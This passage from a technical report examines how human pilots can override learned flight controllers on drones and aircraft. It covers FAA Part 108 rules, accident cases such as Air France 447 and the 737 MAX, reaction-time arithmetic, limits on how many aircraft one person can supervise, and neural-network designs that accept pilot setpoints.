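DroneUp, a drone services company, has a different concern. It opposes removing the remote pilot's role because it considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title with weaker standards than aviation's established safety positions. It wants more thorough training and clearer accountability. A remote pilot who meets those standards could still work entirely with a touchscreen.

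The training company Drone U raises the objection most relevant to a takeover path. Its *Part 108* accepts that automation should normally come first, but recommends that pilots or supervisors keep the authority to override it manually "in degraded conditions". This is the case for an emergency stick. But the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would not require anyone on duty to know how to use one, so the FAA would have to bring back some of the pilot training it proposes to drop.

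The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 on two other subjects, which aircraft should give way and how crewed aircraft should broadcast their positions. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline. The ban on sticks remains a proposal until the rule becomes final, and the FAA could still soften section 108.810 or add a route for manual flying. Designers planning an aircraft for Part 108 should allow for either outcome.

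Even if the ban survives, a developer could still use a safety pilot. A drone under 55 pounds can fly under Part 107 during development, in sight of a pilot with an ordinary controller, and then enter service under Part 108 without that controller. A heavier drone would need some other authorisation for its manual test flights.

### Aircraft already flying without a stick

Large aircraft have flown without stick control for decades. The Global Hawk, an American surveillance aircraft with a wingspan similar to an airliner's, first flew in 1998. It follows a programmed route, and a pilot on the ground uses a keyboard and mouse to change the route or order a new heading, altitude or speed. The FAA proposes something close to this for Part 108, although the Air Force uses trained pilots.

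The Global Hawk also shows the danger of the crudest form of human authority, a command that ends the flight. Such a command protects people on the ground only if nobody can trigger it by accident. In March 1999 a prototype crashed in California after it received and correctly executed a flight-termination signal that a team at another test range had sent during a test.

The FAA's 2022 airworthiness criteria for the Matternet M2, a delivery quadrotor, required tests in which the pilot rerouted the aircraft in flight and safely discontinued the flight. The pilot also had to be able to abort a takeoff or landing. An operator can do all of this with buttons.

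Two air taxis apply the same principle to carrying passengers. The EH216-S, a two-seater from the Chinese company EHang, received a type certificate from China's aviation authority in October 2023. Its passengers have no flight controls. It flies preset routes while staff at a ground centre monitor it, and EHang's safety concept relies on them to intervene in an emergency. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-seater without a pilot on board. When Wisk presented the design in 2022, it said supervisors on the ground would oversee every flight and could take control if needed. Since neither the aircraft nor the ground station has a stick, taking control presumably means giving the aircraft new instructions.

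Combat aircraft are moving in this direction too. The American company Anduril first flew its YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet designed to accompany fighters, in October 2025. Anduril said nobody steered it remotely with a stick and throttle. The jet followed a mission plan, managed its own controls and engine, and returned to land at the push of a button.

These aircraft don't necessarily use neural networks to fly. The Global Hawk's controllers are conventional and predate modern reinforcement learning. Wisk described its decision-making software as following fixed procedures with predictable results. An ordinary autopilot can take an order to return and land as easily as a learned policy can.

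The Global Hawk has no stick, but its pilot can bypass the planned route and give a heading and an altitude to lower-level controllers, which still work when the route is wrong. An end-to-end policy has no separate lower-level controllers. A designer who cites the Global Hawk as a precedent for a learned controller without a manual mode therefore needs an inner loop, or a fallback controller, that can carry out a supervisor's simple commands when the policy cannot.

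The table below shows the minimum authority a person must have over each class of aircraft. The last column covers a policy that accepts only waypoints, and includes only the rules on human control, not the approval of learned software.

| Aircraft | Least that a person must be able to do | Could a navigation-only policy comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner, US or EU | Disconnect the autopilot at once and fly by hand | Only as an autopilot mode, with separate manual controls |
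| Small US drone, Part 107 | Redirect or land it in time to give way | Yes, if it responds quickly enough and can be told to land |
| The same drone with an uncertificated person at the controls | Supervising pilot takes direct control immediately | Doubtful without a manual mode |
| EU open category, classes C0 to C3 | Keep control throughout, except during a lost link | Probably, if the pilot can always redirect and land it |
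| EU class C4 | Steer it, with automation limited to stabilisation and lost-link help | No |
| EU classes C5 and C6 | Control it, and end the flight independently of the flight controls (tethered C5 drones excepted) | Only with a separate cutoff |
| EU specific category, individual authorisation | Whatever the risk assessment calls for | Possibly, even without a means of intervention |
| Remotely piloted aircraft on an international flight | Manage the flight from the ground | Possibly, with the consent of each country it flies over |
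| US drone under Part 108, as proposed | Give simple commands, where a flight coordinator is required | Probably, if it can carry out those commands; a stick would probably be barred |
| Passenger aircraft with no pilot on board | Whatever the authority sets for that design | Only if the authority accepts supervision without manual control |

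## When a human takeover helps and when it comes too late

To help, a pilot who takes over from a failing policy must have information the policy lacks and enough time to act on it. Supporters and opponents of manual override disagree largely about how often both conditions hold. Accident investigations and simulator studies partly answer this question, but nearly all of that evidence comes from aircraft with conventional autopilots.

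### What a person can add

When a sensor fails, a learned policy keeps acting on the false reading, but a person who can see the aircraft has a second source of information. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes the loss of a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, in November 2000. Ground handlers had damaged its antennas, and its radar altimeter read 2 feet while it hovered at 500 feet. When commanded to land, it descended 2 feet, and the computer registered a completed landing and shut down the engine. Anyone watching from nearby could have seen that the reading was wrong and withheld the landing command. The software was conventional, but a learned policy that takes height as an input would be just as vulnerable.

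A remote pilot loses this advantage if everything on the screen comes from the aircraft's own sensors. In Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009), Brigadier General Guy Walsh, whose wing launched and landed Predator drones in Afghanistan, compared the pilot's view to looking through a soda straw. If designers count on the pilot to catch sensor faults, they therefore have to provide an independent source of information, such as a second altimeter or a camera that the policy does not use.

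People may also do better than a learned controller in situations that its training never covered. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, recommends drawing on the judgement of pilots who can override a control system in exceptional conditions. The workshop did not measure how well such overrides work, but the reasoning is sound within limits, since a policy trained to reach waypoints cannot recognise that the field below is a playground.

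An engine failure on an MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, in August 2025 shows how automation and a crew can divide the work. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, the aircraft tried to restart its engine automatically five seconds after the malfunction, faster than people could have, and tried again moments later. Both attempts failed, as did two manual restarts by the crew. The crew then chose a relatively isolated patch of ground for a forced landing, where a crash would do the least harm. They would not have needed manual control for this if the flight controller could glide to a point they chose, but a learned controller trained only with a working engine might not be able to.

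### A time budget

Some failures leave no time for judgement. Suppose a quadrotor is hovering upright when its policy stops producing any lift, and a working controller takes over t seconds later. By then the drone has fallen ½gt² and is descending at speed gt. If the new controller gives it a net upward acceleration a, stopping the fall takes another (gt)²/2a. The height needed is therefore

H = ½gt²(1 + g/a)

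A pilot might need 1 second to notice the fall, 0.7 seconds to decide and 0.5 seconds to reach the switch, so t = 2.2 seconds. If the motors can produce thrust equal to twice the drone's weight, then a = g, and the height H needed to stop the fall is about 47 metres. With an automatic switch that acts in 0.1 seconds, H is about 10 centimetres.

These figures are illustrative. The formula leaves out air resistance, which the last column of the table includes for a drone that cannot fall faster than 20 metres per second.

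| Delay before control returns | Height needed, no drag | Height needed, with drag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| 1 second | 10 m | 9 m |
| 2.2 seconds | 47 m | 30 m |
| 5 seconds | 245 m | 86 m |

Small drones normally have to stay below about 120 metres, so one that falls for five seconds before its pilot responds loses most of the available height, even with drag. Five seconds is not an especially slow response. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), a NASA simulation study, found that pilots controlling one drone took 5 seconds on average to begin responding to a traffic alert, and about 12 to send the drone a command. They would probably react faster to a falling aircraft, because the traffic alerts gave them about 25 or 55 seconds to act, depending on the type. However, the alerts also told them what was wrong.

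Other simplifications make the estimate too optimistic. The formula assumes that the motors respond at once and the drone stays upright, but a real drone would probably tumble and have to right itself first. If the drone's thrust were only 1.75 times its weight, like the small Crazyflie's, it would need 55 metres rather than 47. If a motor has broken, switching controllers may not help.

Suppose a drifting position sensor carries a drone towards a wall 20 metres away at 20 centimetres per second. The pilot has 100 seconds before the drone hits the wall, and if the pilot takes 15 seconds to respond, the drone moves 3 metres. If the drone has been given the wrong destination, the pilot may have several minutes to take over, but a runtime monitor might not detect the error because the policy is flying correctly to the place it was given.

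The arithmetic supports giving slow failures, such as a wrong destination or a drifting sensor, to people and fast ones to automatic protection. A safety pilot on a test flight can handle somewhat faster failures than an ordinary operator, because the pilot expects trouble and has a finger on the switch. One accident can involve both slow and fast failures. The Fire Scout's altimeter was wrong before anyone gave the order to land, but an object dropped from 500 feet hits the ground in under six seconds.

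### Surprise, skill and assumed reaction times

A crew that has time to act still needs to understand what is happening. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The pilot at the controls raised the nose and held it up until the wing stalled, losing much of its lift. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, and the controls worked throughout. But according to the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea about four minutes and twenty seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

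This failure left enough time for a human crew to handle it. A crew that held a normal pitch angle and thrust setting would probably have flown on safely. The accident is also evidence against designing a learned controller to fly until its sensors fail and then hand the aircraft to a person, who would have to take over at the hardest moment with the same bad data.

Simulator experiments help separate the effects of surprise from lack of skill. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well to stalls, wind shear and engine failures when these occurred as they do in training. When the same events came unexpectedly, the pilots' responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot.

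A second experiment, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), tested 16 airline pilots flying without their usual automation. Their aircraft control and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Automation may therefore weaken these thinking skills more than the hand-flying skills that people commonly worry about. When a pilot takes over from a policy, recognising the failure matters at least as much as moving the stick. These were professional pilots with years of hand-flying experience, so the result is weak evidence about drone operators who never learned to fly by hand.

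Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of assuming in a safety assessment that pilots will respond quickly. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and had found the result catastrophic.

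According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, one reason for the gap is that Boeing tested pilots' responses by triggering MCAS alone. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to find the cause among several alarms. A designer who measures takeover times by only switching off the policy would repeat this mistake. The test needs to include the sensor fault and every alarm that comes with it.

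A takeover did work once, on the evening before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power to the motor that MCAS was using, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power but then could not turn the backup trim wheel by hand. The outcomes depended as much on finding the right switch, and having a backup that worked at the aircraft's speed, as on the time available.

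MCAS, an automatic safeguard that acted quickly on data from one faulty sensor, also complicates the case for automatic protection. A runtime monitor that shares its sensors with the policy could wrongly switch out a policy that is flying well, or fail to detect one that is flying badly.

Williams describes two accidents in which people were watching and the aircraft was still lost or badly damaged. In one, a Global Hawk had diverted to another airport, and its crew ordered it to taxi. They did not know that planning software had entered a taxi speed of 155 knots. The software automatically applied that speed between any two waypoints that differed enough in height, and its developers had not foreseen that two points on the ground might differ that much. The aircraft ran off the runway at a turn and its nose gear collapsed. The mistake had been in the plan since before takeoff, which left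 hours to find it, but a person can correct a slow failure only if the display makes it visible.

The other aircraft, Helios, was a very light, high-altitude NASA drone that broke up in turbulence in June 2003. Its pilot had only autopilot-style inputs, much like someone supervising a policy that accepts only waypoints. The accident investigators noted that the control panel gave the pilot neither direct control of attitude nor a way to see that loss of control was coming. Of the accidents on record, this comes closest to one blamed on a missing manual mode. But a control stick alone might not have saved the aircraft, because the turbulence exceeded what it could withstand and the pilot was already overloaded with preparations for handing over to another crew.

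### Landing by hand and landing automatically

The US military has used both human and automatic control on similar aircraft, which allows a rough comparison. For years the Air Force landed its Predators by hand, while the Army used automatic landing for its own version, first called the Sky Warrior and later the Gray Eagle.

Of the 195 Predators the Air Force had acquired since 1994, it had lost 65 in accidents by March 2009, Route Fifty reported from Pentagon figures. Human error accounted for 36 percent of the losses, or about 23 aircraft, and 15 percent of the accidents, about 10, happened during landing. John Young, then the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, told reporters that automatic landing could probably have prevented a sixth of the losses, according to Defense Daily. A sixth is about 11 aircraft, slightly more than the number lost during landing, so his estimate holds only if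 automatic landings almost never fail.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reasonably defended the Air Force, pointing out that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator and that the delay in sending commands from the United States had been a leading contributor to landing accidents. A signal relayed by a satellite 36,000 kilometres up takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the aircraft, and the picture takes as long to return, so a pilot sees the effect of a correction about half a second late at best. Placing the landing crews near the runway solved most of this problem without any automation. A pilot steering a policy's waypoint could easily tolerate the same delay, which is one reason to put the remote pilot's commands high in the control cascade.

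A Pentagon spokesman later said that problems with the ground station caused many of the human errors and that the Pentagon had no Army data for comparison, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The evidence therefore doesn't firmly establish which landing method was safer.

Later figures for the Army do show what automatic landing leaves unsolved. The Gray Eagle had 54 accidents from 2011 to 2017, and 35 of them were in the military's most serious class. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) went through the causes of those 35:

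| Apparent cause | Accidents |
|---|---|
| Engine problems | At least 11 |
| Lost link | 7 |
| Uncommanded activity | 4 |
| Flight into a mountain | 3 |
| Out of fuel in a holding pattern | 2 |

Major General Frank Tate of the Army told C4ISRNET that mechanical failures are especially damaging in uncrewed aircraft because nobody is aboard to take the controls and land softly. This is a good argument for having a pilot on board but a weaker one for remote control, since the Reaper's crew in 2025 had remote control and still had to choose a place for a forced landing.

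A pilot cannot take over by radio once the link is lost, so the outcome then depends on what the aircraft does by itself. In September 2009 the Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers over Afghanistan because it had lost remote control of the aircraft and the failsafe mode had not started, Route Fifty reported. The fuel and mountain accidents look like the kind of slow failure that a person is well suited to handle, but people did not prevent them.

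A pilot beside the runway landed the Army's Hunter drone and the similar Pioneer by hand, using a hobbyist-style control box. Williams found that 47 percent of the Hunter's human-factors accidents happened during landing, and that errors by this pilot during takeoff accounted for another 20 percent. For the Pioneer, 68 percent involved the pilot's difficulties in landing. Left and right on the stick are reversed when the aircraft flies towards the pilot, which probably explains much of the trouble. These percentages are shares of accidents involving human error, so they don't give the chance of crashing on any one landing. But they suggest that a person who takes over a drone near the ground takes on the most difficult part of the flight.

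Transferring control can itself cause a crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Reaper whose crew diverted it to another ground station after an electrical fault. The second station tried to take control without calibrating its equipment. The aircraft went into reverse thrust, stalled and lost its flight control systems. The first crew regained control, but by then the aircraft was impossible to land.

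Advocates of automation sometimes overstate what the military record shows. *The Future of Unmanned Aviation in the U.S. Economy* (Cummings, 2014), US Senate testimony by a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, reported that the Predator's annual accident rate had fallen below the average rates for crewed fighters and for bombers. Cummings concluded that some missions were now safer when flown by a computer than by a human. But the Predator still depended on remote pilots, including for its landings, and fighters fly very different missions. The figures show that drones had become much safer, but not that removing the pilot made them safer.

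The Air Force has since adopted automatic landing for the Reaper. It finished testing the system in October 2020, including landings after a lost link and in strong crosswinds, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*. A human crew must still be present to ensure safety, a spokesperson said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

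### One supervisor and several aircraft

Companies that want to leave out the control stick usually also want one person to supervise several aircraft, because that is how they save money. This increases the time the human needs to respond, since the supervisor may be looking at a different aircraft when one fails.

Rorie and colleagues measured how the number of drones under a pilot's control affects response time. Fifteen pilots each flew three 40-minute simulations, with one, three and five Reaper-like drones in varying order. They had to survey areas, watch a sensor and avoid traffic. When there was a single conflict and it involved the drone they were already watching, pilots took about 12 seconds on average to send a command, however many drones there were. When it involved another drone, the average rose to 14 seconds with three drones and nearly 16 with five. When two drones had conflicts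 at once, pilots took about 30 seconds to send a command to the one they were not watching with three drones, and 28 with five.

Even so, the pilots almost always kept their drones a safe distance from other traffic. They were responsible for three losses of safe separation: none with one drone, one with three and two with five. Only one of these came from responding too slowly. The alerts in the double conflicts came about 55 seconds before the drones would get too close, so a 30-second wait was tolerable, but it would be too long for a falling quadrotor.

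An operator should expect worse results than these for two reasons. The researchers excluded a sixteenth pilot whose responses were extremely slow, but a safety assessment has to allow for the slowest person on duty as well as the average one. The pilots also rated their workload more than twice as high with five drones as with one, and one pilot called five drones the maximum and recommended two-hour shifts.

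The most recent test involved air taxis. In July, Wisk (2026) announced that it and NASA had simulated one supervisor managing three autonomous aircraft among conventional traffic near San Francisco. Wisk said the exercise supported the feasibility of that ratio. NASA supplied the air traffic controllers and Wisk the supervisors. The journalist Paul Brinkmann reported that the simulation ran for four days and sometimes gave one supervisor more than one emergency at a time. Wisk would not tell him how many flights it simulated at once or per day.

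The teams measured response times, situational awareness and workload, but Wisk's announcement included no figures for any of them, so readers cannot tell how close the supervisors came to being overwhelmed. The supervisors were also giving instructions to automation that worked as designed. The test did not cover flying one of the aircraft by hand, which would take the supervisor's attention off the other two.

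Other research suggests that one person can safely supervise only a few aircraft, and that the number depends on the job. In January 2026, Aerospace America reported on work by NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology, which concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task. That conclusion is closer to expert opinion than to a measured limit, because it rested partly on operators' reactions to static mock-ups of a ten-aircraft display. In a study described in Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, pilots supervised four aircraft successfully but did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially two at once.

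*Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision (DRACO)* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) lists the delivery company Zipline as having one person for 24 drones. It also cites earlier research suggesting that performance drops significantly once a task takes up more than 70 percent of a person's time. If each aircraft needs attention for two minutes in every ten, three aircraft take up 60 percent of the supervisor's time and four take up 80 percent. Zipline's ratio is possible only if each drone needs very little attention. Talking to air traffic control may take more attention than the aircraft do. Commercial UAV News reported research from a NASA working group that found communication, rather than the number of aircraft, was the main source of workload.

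All of these ratios are less reassuring if several aircraft fail together, which is a particular danger when they run copies of the same frozen policy. Jamming satellite navigation over a city could leave all three air taxis without a position estimate within seconds, and any situation missing from the training of one would be missing from the training of the others. A supervisor could manually fly only one at a time, so the other two would need fallback controllers that could keep them safe without help.

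## Network designs that let a pilot steer

Designers who plan for a pilot before training can bring stick commands into a learned controller in five ways, which differ mainly in where the command enters the control cascade. The entry point determines how much a takeover can fix, because the pilot bypasses only the layers above it. A fault in a network below that point still affects the aircraft after the pilot takes over.

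| Design | Signal path | What the pilot commands | What still works if the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned outer loop | Network → thrust and body rates → conventional inner loop → motors | Thrust and body rates, or a bank angle through a conventional attitude controller | The whole inner loop |
| Learned inner loop | Autopilot or pilot → body rates → network → motors | Body rates and throttle | Nothing that can stabilise a quadrotor |
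| Learned layers joined at a setpoint | Upper network → pitch angle or pitch rate → lower network → control surfaces | The setpoint between the networks | The lower network, if only the upper one has failed |
| One policy with several kinds of command | Mode flag and command → network → body rates or motors | Whatever the flag selects | A conventional inner loop, if the designers kept one |
| Shared control | Network's command and pilot's command → blend → inner loop | Part of the final command | The inner loop, but the faulty network keeps contributing until someone cuts it off |

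The designs differ in how they handle the following task. An aircraft is heading for a waypoint straight ahead, and the pilot wants it to bank 20 degrees to the right and hold that angle, perhaps to turn away from a crowd. At that angle, a quadrotor accelerates sideways at g tan 20°, or about 3.6 metres per second squared, and needs 6 percent more thrust to keep its height, while a small aeroplane flying at 20 metres per second turns at about 10 degrees per second.

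### A learned outer loop

The best-known example is Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). Onboard software estimates the drone's position, velocity and orientation from a camera and motion sensors, and corrects the estimate when it detects a racing gate whose position it has stored. The network receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's state, 12 for the corners of the next gate and 4 for its own previous command. It outputs a command for thrust and body rates. Betaflight, open-source flight software popular with racing pilots, uses a PID controller to turn that command into motor speeds.

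Human racing pilots send Betaflight the same four quantities. Its controller has some quirks that suit them, such as prioritizing rotation when the motors cannot deliver everything commanded. Kaufmann and colleagues kept the controller unchanged and reproduced its quirks in their simulator, which predicted individual motor commands to within 1 percent. The network therefore learned to fly through an inner loop built for people. Training a network around the existing inner loop is a good approach for an aircraft that needs a takeover path, because a loop retuned to suit the network might handle strangely when a pilot needs it.

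Training took 50 minutes on one workstation, with 100 simulated drones flying in parallel. The reward favoured progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view and smooth commands, and it penalised crashes. The researchers then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, added the sensor and aerodynamic errors they found to the simulator, and trained the network a little more. The training did not include stick commands, which were unnecessary because a pilot who takes over does not use the network.

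Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Four of its ten losses came from hitting a gate and four from hitting the opponent. The human pilots could crash at full speed and carry on if the hardware still worked, but Swift was not trained to recover from a crash, so a pilot takeover could have been useful then. The races did not test takeover because the human pilots were flying the rival drones.

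For the 20-degree bank, a switch replaces the network's four outputs with the pilot's. A racing pilot could roll at 100 degrees per second for a fifth of a second, centre the stick and add a little throttle. Most people would do better with a conventional attitude controller between the stick and the body-rate loop. With a gain of 6 per second, this controller starts the roll at 120 degrees per second and reaches 19 degrees of bank in half a second. Either way, a pilot who can see the drone can fly it even if the position estimate has failed.

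This layer has since become a common place to attach a learned controller, and Huang and colleagues recommended it in 2025.

### A learned inner loop

Neuroflight, from Boston University, uses a neural network in place of Betaflight's PID controller to carry out the pilot's commands. In *Neuroflight*, Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros (2019) objected that earlier research on neural autopilots did not deal with overriding them, which they called "essential to be used in practice". Their own interest came from drone racing, where the pilot commands the drone's rates of rotation by hand and mixes in throttle to move it through the air, as Koch (2019) explains in *Flight Controller Synthesis via Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

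The network takes six inputs: for each of the three axes, the difference between the commanded and measured rotation rates, and the change in that difference since the previous step. Its four outputs, y₁ to y₄, give motor power as a fraction of full power. The commanded rates arrive through a port that can connect to either the pilot's radio receiver or an autopilot computer, so the network processes both in the same way.

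The network has no input for throttle. Other software adds it afterwards, giving motor i the power

uᵢ = yᵢ + T(1 − max y)

where T is the pilot's throttle setting and max y is the largest of the network's four outputs. If the pilot sets 60 percent throttle and the largest output is 0.3, each motor receives an extra 42 percent. During a violent roll in which one output reaches 0.8, the extra is only 12 percent. The pilot's control over height therefore depends on how hard the network is working to rotate the drone.

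Koch and colleagues trained the network in a simulator that held the drone's centre in place and let it rotate freely. In their first version, each exercise started from rest and ended at a random rate of rotation, so the network never had to stop a rotation, which a pilot commands by centring the stick. The second version alternated random commands with commands to return to rest. It also rewarded low motor power. The simulated drone could sit still with all four motors at any equal speed, but a real one would climb without the pilot's command if the motors ran too fast. The finished network ran more than 2,670 times a second on a small flight-control chip, and a pilot flew rolls, flips and other aerobatics with it.

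Those flights made the method look more dependable than it was. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) reported in *How to Train your Quadrotor* that only one of dozens of networks trained this way was controllable on the real drone. The developers had to find it by trial and error in basic flight tests. Even the best network made the motor commands oscillate, which heated the motors and drained power.

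The 2020 successor used a simpler reward and training commands closer to those of a real pilot. Every network trained with it and put on the drone oscillated much less. The peak frequency fell from 330 to 130 cycles per second, and the average error was 4.2 degrees per second. Mysore and colleagues found that these networks outperformed a tuned PID controller. The training commands matter for any network that will take a pilot's stick inputs, so designers should record how pilots move the sticks, including sudden reversals and releases, and train the networks on those recordings.

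To bank 20 degrees, the pilot makes the same stick movements as with Swift's inner loop, or uses the same conventional attitude controller. If the body-rate error were a steady 4.2 degrees per second, an attitude controller with a gain of 6 per second would settle only 0.7 degrees from the requested bank. But every correction passes through the network, so taking over from the autopilot won't stop an oscillation that the network itself is causing. Neuroflight replaced the PID controller instead of keeping it in reserve, so a cautious designer would add one back as a fallback, with its own switch.

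NASA took a less drastic approach in its experiments with a modified F-15. A network added corrections to a conventional controller, and test pilots could fly with or without them. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) reports that after mixed results from 2006 to 2008, a revised version performed significantly better in 2009, but because such controllers were complex and unpredictable, NASA started a new programme on simpler ones. The F-15's network kept learning in flight, which Neuroflight's does not, so the experience is only a partial guide. Keeping a conventional controller that can fly the aircraft without the network is still the more cautious choice.

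### Learned layers joined at a setpoint

Researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) have divided the cascade between several learned controllers, partly because small problems are easier to learn. Hoogvliet (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Model-Free Flight Control*, compared two ways of teaching a simulated F-16 to hold a commanded altitude. A single controller needed a table with an entry for every combination of three measurements and one elevator command. With 25 values for each, the table had 25⁴, or 390,625, entries.

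The alternative was a chain of three controllers. The top one turned the altitude error into a flight-path angle (the angle at which the aircraft climbs or descends), the middle one turned the flight-path error into a pitch rate, and the bottom one turned the pitch-rate error into an elevator position. Each controller's table had only 25² entries, for a total of 1,875. Hoogvliet also noted that the chain is more transparent than a single controller because people can inspect the signals between the layers. A pilot could also replace one of those signals.

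*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Dally and van Kampen, 2022) applied the idea to a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation business jet, using neural networks instead of tables. The lower network receives the errors in pitch, bank and sideslip (how far the nose points away from the oncoming air), the body rates, and the current positions of the control surfaces. It moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder in small steps. The upper network adjusts the pitch setpoint based on its current value and the altitude error. A conventional controller manages airspeed.

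The researchers first trained the lower network alone, on sudden changes in the commanded pitch and bank. After it had learned to follow them, they trained the upper network to use it. This order helps a pilot greatly, because the lower network learns to obey a pitch or bank command whatever its source.

The Citation controller suits the 20-degree task particularly well because its upper network sets only pitch, and the bank command comes from outside. A navigation system would supply that command on the way to a waypoint. The pilot replaces it with 20 degrees, and the upper network keeps holding altitude. At the simulated speed of 90 metres per second, the jet turns at a little over 2 degrees per second. The bank angle is well within the controller's range, since it flew climbing turns at 40 degrees of bank with altitude errors of 15 metres or less.

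A fault in the lower network or the control surfaces would still affect the pilot. With the rudder jammed at 15 degrees, Dally and van Kampen found steady errors of about 15 degrees in bank and 5 degrees in pitch. The jet still climbed as commanded because the upper network compensated by setting a higher pitch than usual. A pilot could do the same with bank. If the error stayed constant and a request for 20 degrees produced only 5, a request for 35 would produce 20. If the lower network lost control altogether, neither the pilot nor the upper network could fly the jet through that network.

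More recent work at TU Delft lets both networks learn during flight. In *Improving Action Smoothness for a Cascaded Online Learning Flight Control System*, Li and van Kampen (2025) simulated a fast, slender vehicle. The upper network controls the angle of attack (the angle at which the vehicle meets the oncoming air) by setting a pitch rate, and the lower network moves a control surface to achieve that rate. Both start from random weights. Because oscillating commands can destabilise networks linked in this way, the researchers penalised abrupt changes during learning and put a filter between the networks to smooth the pitch-rate command.

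If a pilot takes over at the pitch-rate command, the filter would delay the pilot's inputs as well as the network's, so the designer has to decide whether the stick input enters before or after the filter. And if the lower network keeps learning, the aircraft's response to the stick may change while the pilot is using it. Freezing the weights at takeover would avoid this, but would also stop the network from adapting to the damage that may have caused the takeover. Li and van Kampen simulated only the pitch axis, so their controller cannot carry out the 20-degree bank. A version for the roll axis could use a bank angle and a roll rate in the same way.

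### Why the setpoint needs a physical meaning

Splitting a controller into layers does not by itself give the pilot something to command. Suppose an upper network turns the observation o and the goal g into a signal z, and a lower network turns o and z into motor commands a:

z = π_H(o, g), a = π_L(o, z)

If training rewards only the final result, such as reaching the waypoint, the meaning of z is arbitrary. For any reversible code T, the upper network could output T(z) instead of z, and the lower network could apply T⁻¹ before acting. The motor commands and the reward would be the same. Training therefore doesn't favor a code in which 0.3 means "bank right" over one in which it means "bank left and climb". Two networks trained on the same task could use different codes.

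Rewarding the lower network for matching a measurable quantity to z removes this freedom. For bank angle φ, the reward could include −|φ − z|. A network that responded to z = 20 by banking 12 degrees would lose reward, so training pushes it towards the designer's intended meaning. The lower network must be trained or designed to follow the bank signal, because labelling it "bank" in the software is not enough.

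Engineers can also compare a signal in degrees with gyroscope readings to detect when the lower network has stopped following commands. They can limit the signal too, as Li and van Kampen did when they capped the commanded pitch rate at 20 degrees per second. To choose a sensible limit for an abstract code, engineers would first have to find out what each value does.

*End-to-End Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Flight Control* (Ge, 2021) describes a learned-options controller from TU Delft that is a useful test because it contains both kinds of signal. An option is a small policy that runs until some condition ends it. Hoogvliet had also used options, but each one held an ordinary setpoint, such as a pitch rate, until the aircraft reached it, the situation changed or time ran out. Ge's controller learned both its options and the rules for switching between them during training.

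Two conventional PID controllers turn a height error into a pitch-rate setpoint and pass it to the learned controller. The upper part of the learned controller then chooses between two options, each of which moves the elevator differently. A pilot could replace the PID controllers and command a pitch rate in degrees per second. Inside the learned controller, the pilot could only choose between "option 0" and "option 1".

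The options did not correspond to manoeuvres a pilot would recognise. After the initial training in simulation, the controller mostly used option 1 while the angle of attack was increasing and option 0 while it was decreasing. It then kept learning during a simulated flight, in which it used option 0 a little over half the time in the climb, 76 percent in the descent and between 71 and 90 percent in level flight. A pilot who selected option 0 would not be selecting a climb, a descent or level flight, and the option's effect could change as the controller learned.

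The abstract layer did help. With two options, the controller completed 99 of 100 simulated flights, compared with 60 for a version with one. When Ge simulated damage to the tail, the figures were 99 and 68. A designer who wants this adaptability can keep abstract codes inside a module, as long as the whole module follows a physical setpoint. But Ge judged this controller unsuitable for flight because its rapid elevator movements would wear out the actuators and cause vibration, a problem he traced partly to frequent switching between options. The controller also controls only pitch, so it cannot bank the aircraft.

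### One policy with several kinds of command

A single network can learn both to navigate and to follow a pilot's commands if one of its inputs is a mode flag m that distinguishes the two jobs. The reward measures progress towards the waypoint when m = 0 and how closely the aircraft follows the pilot's command when m = 1. Training varies the flag and the commands, so the network learns to respond to both.

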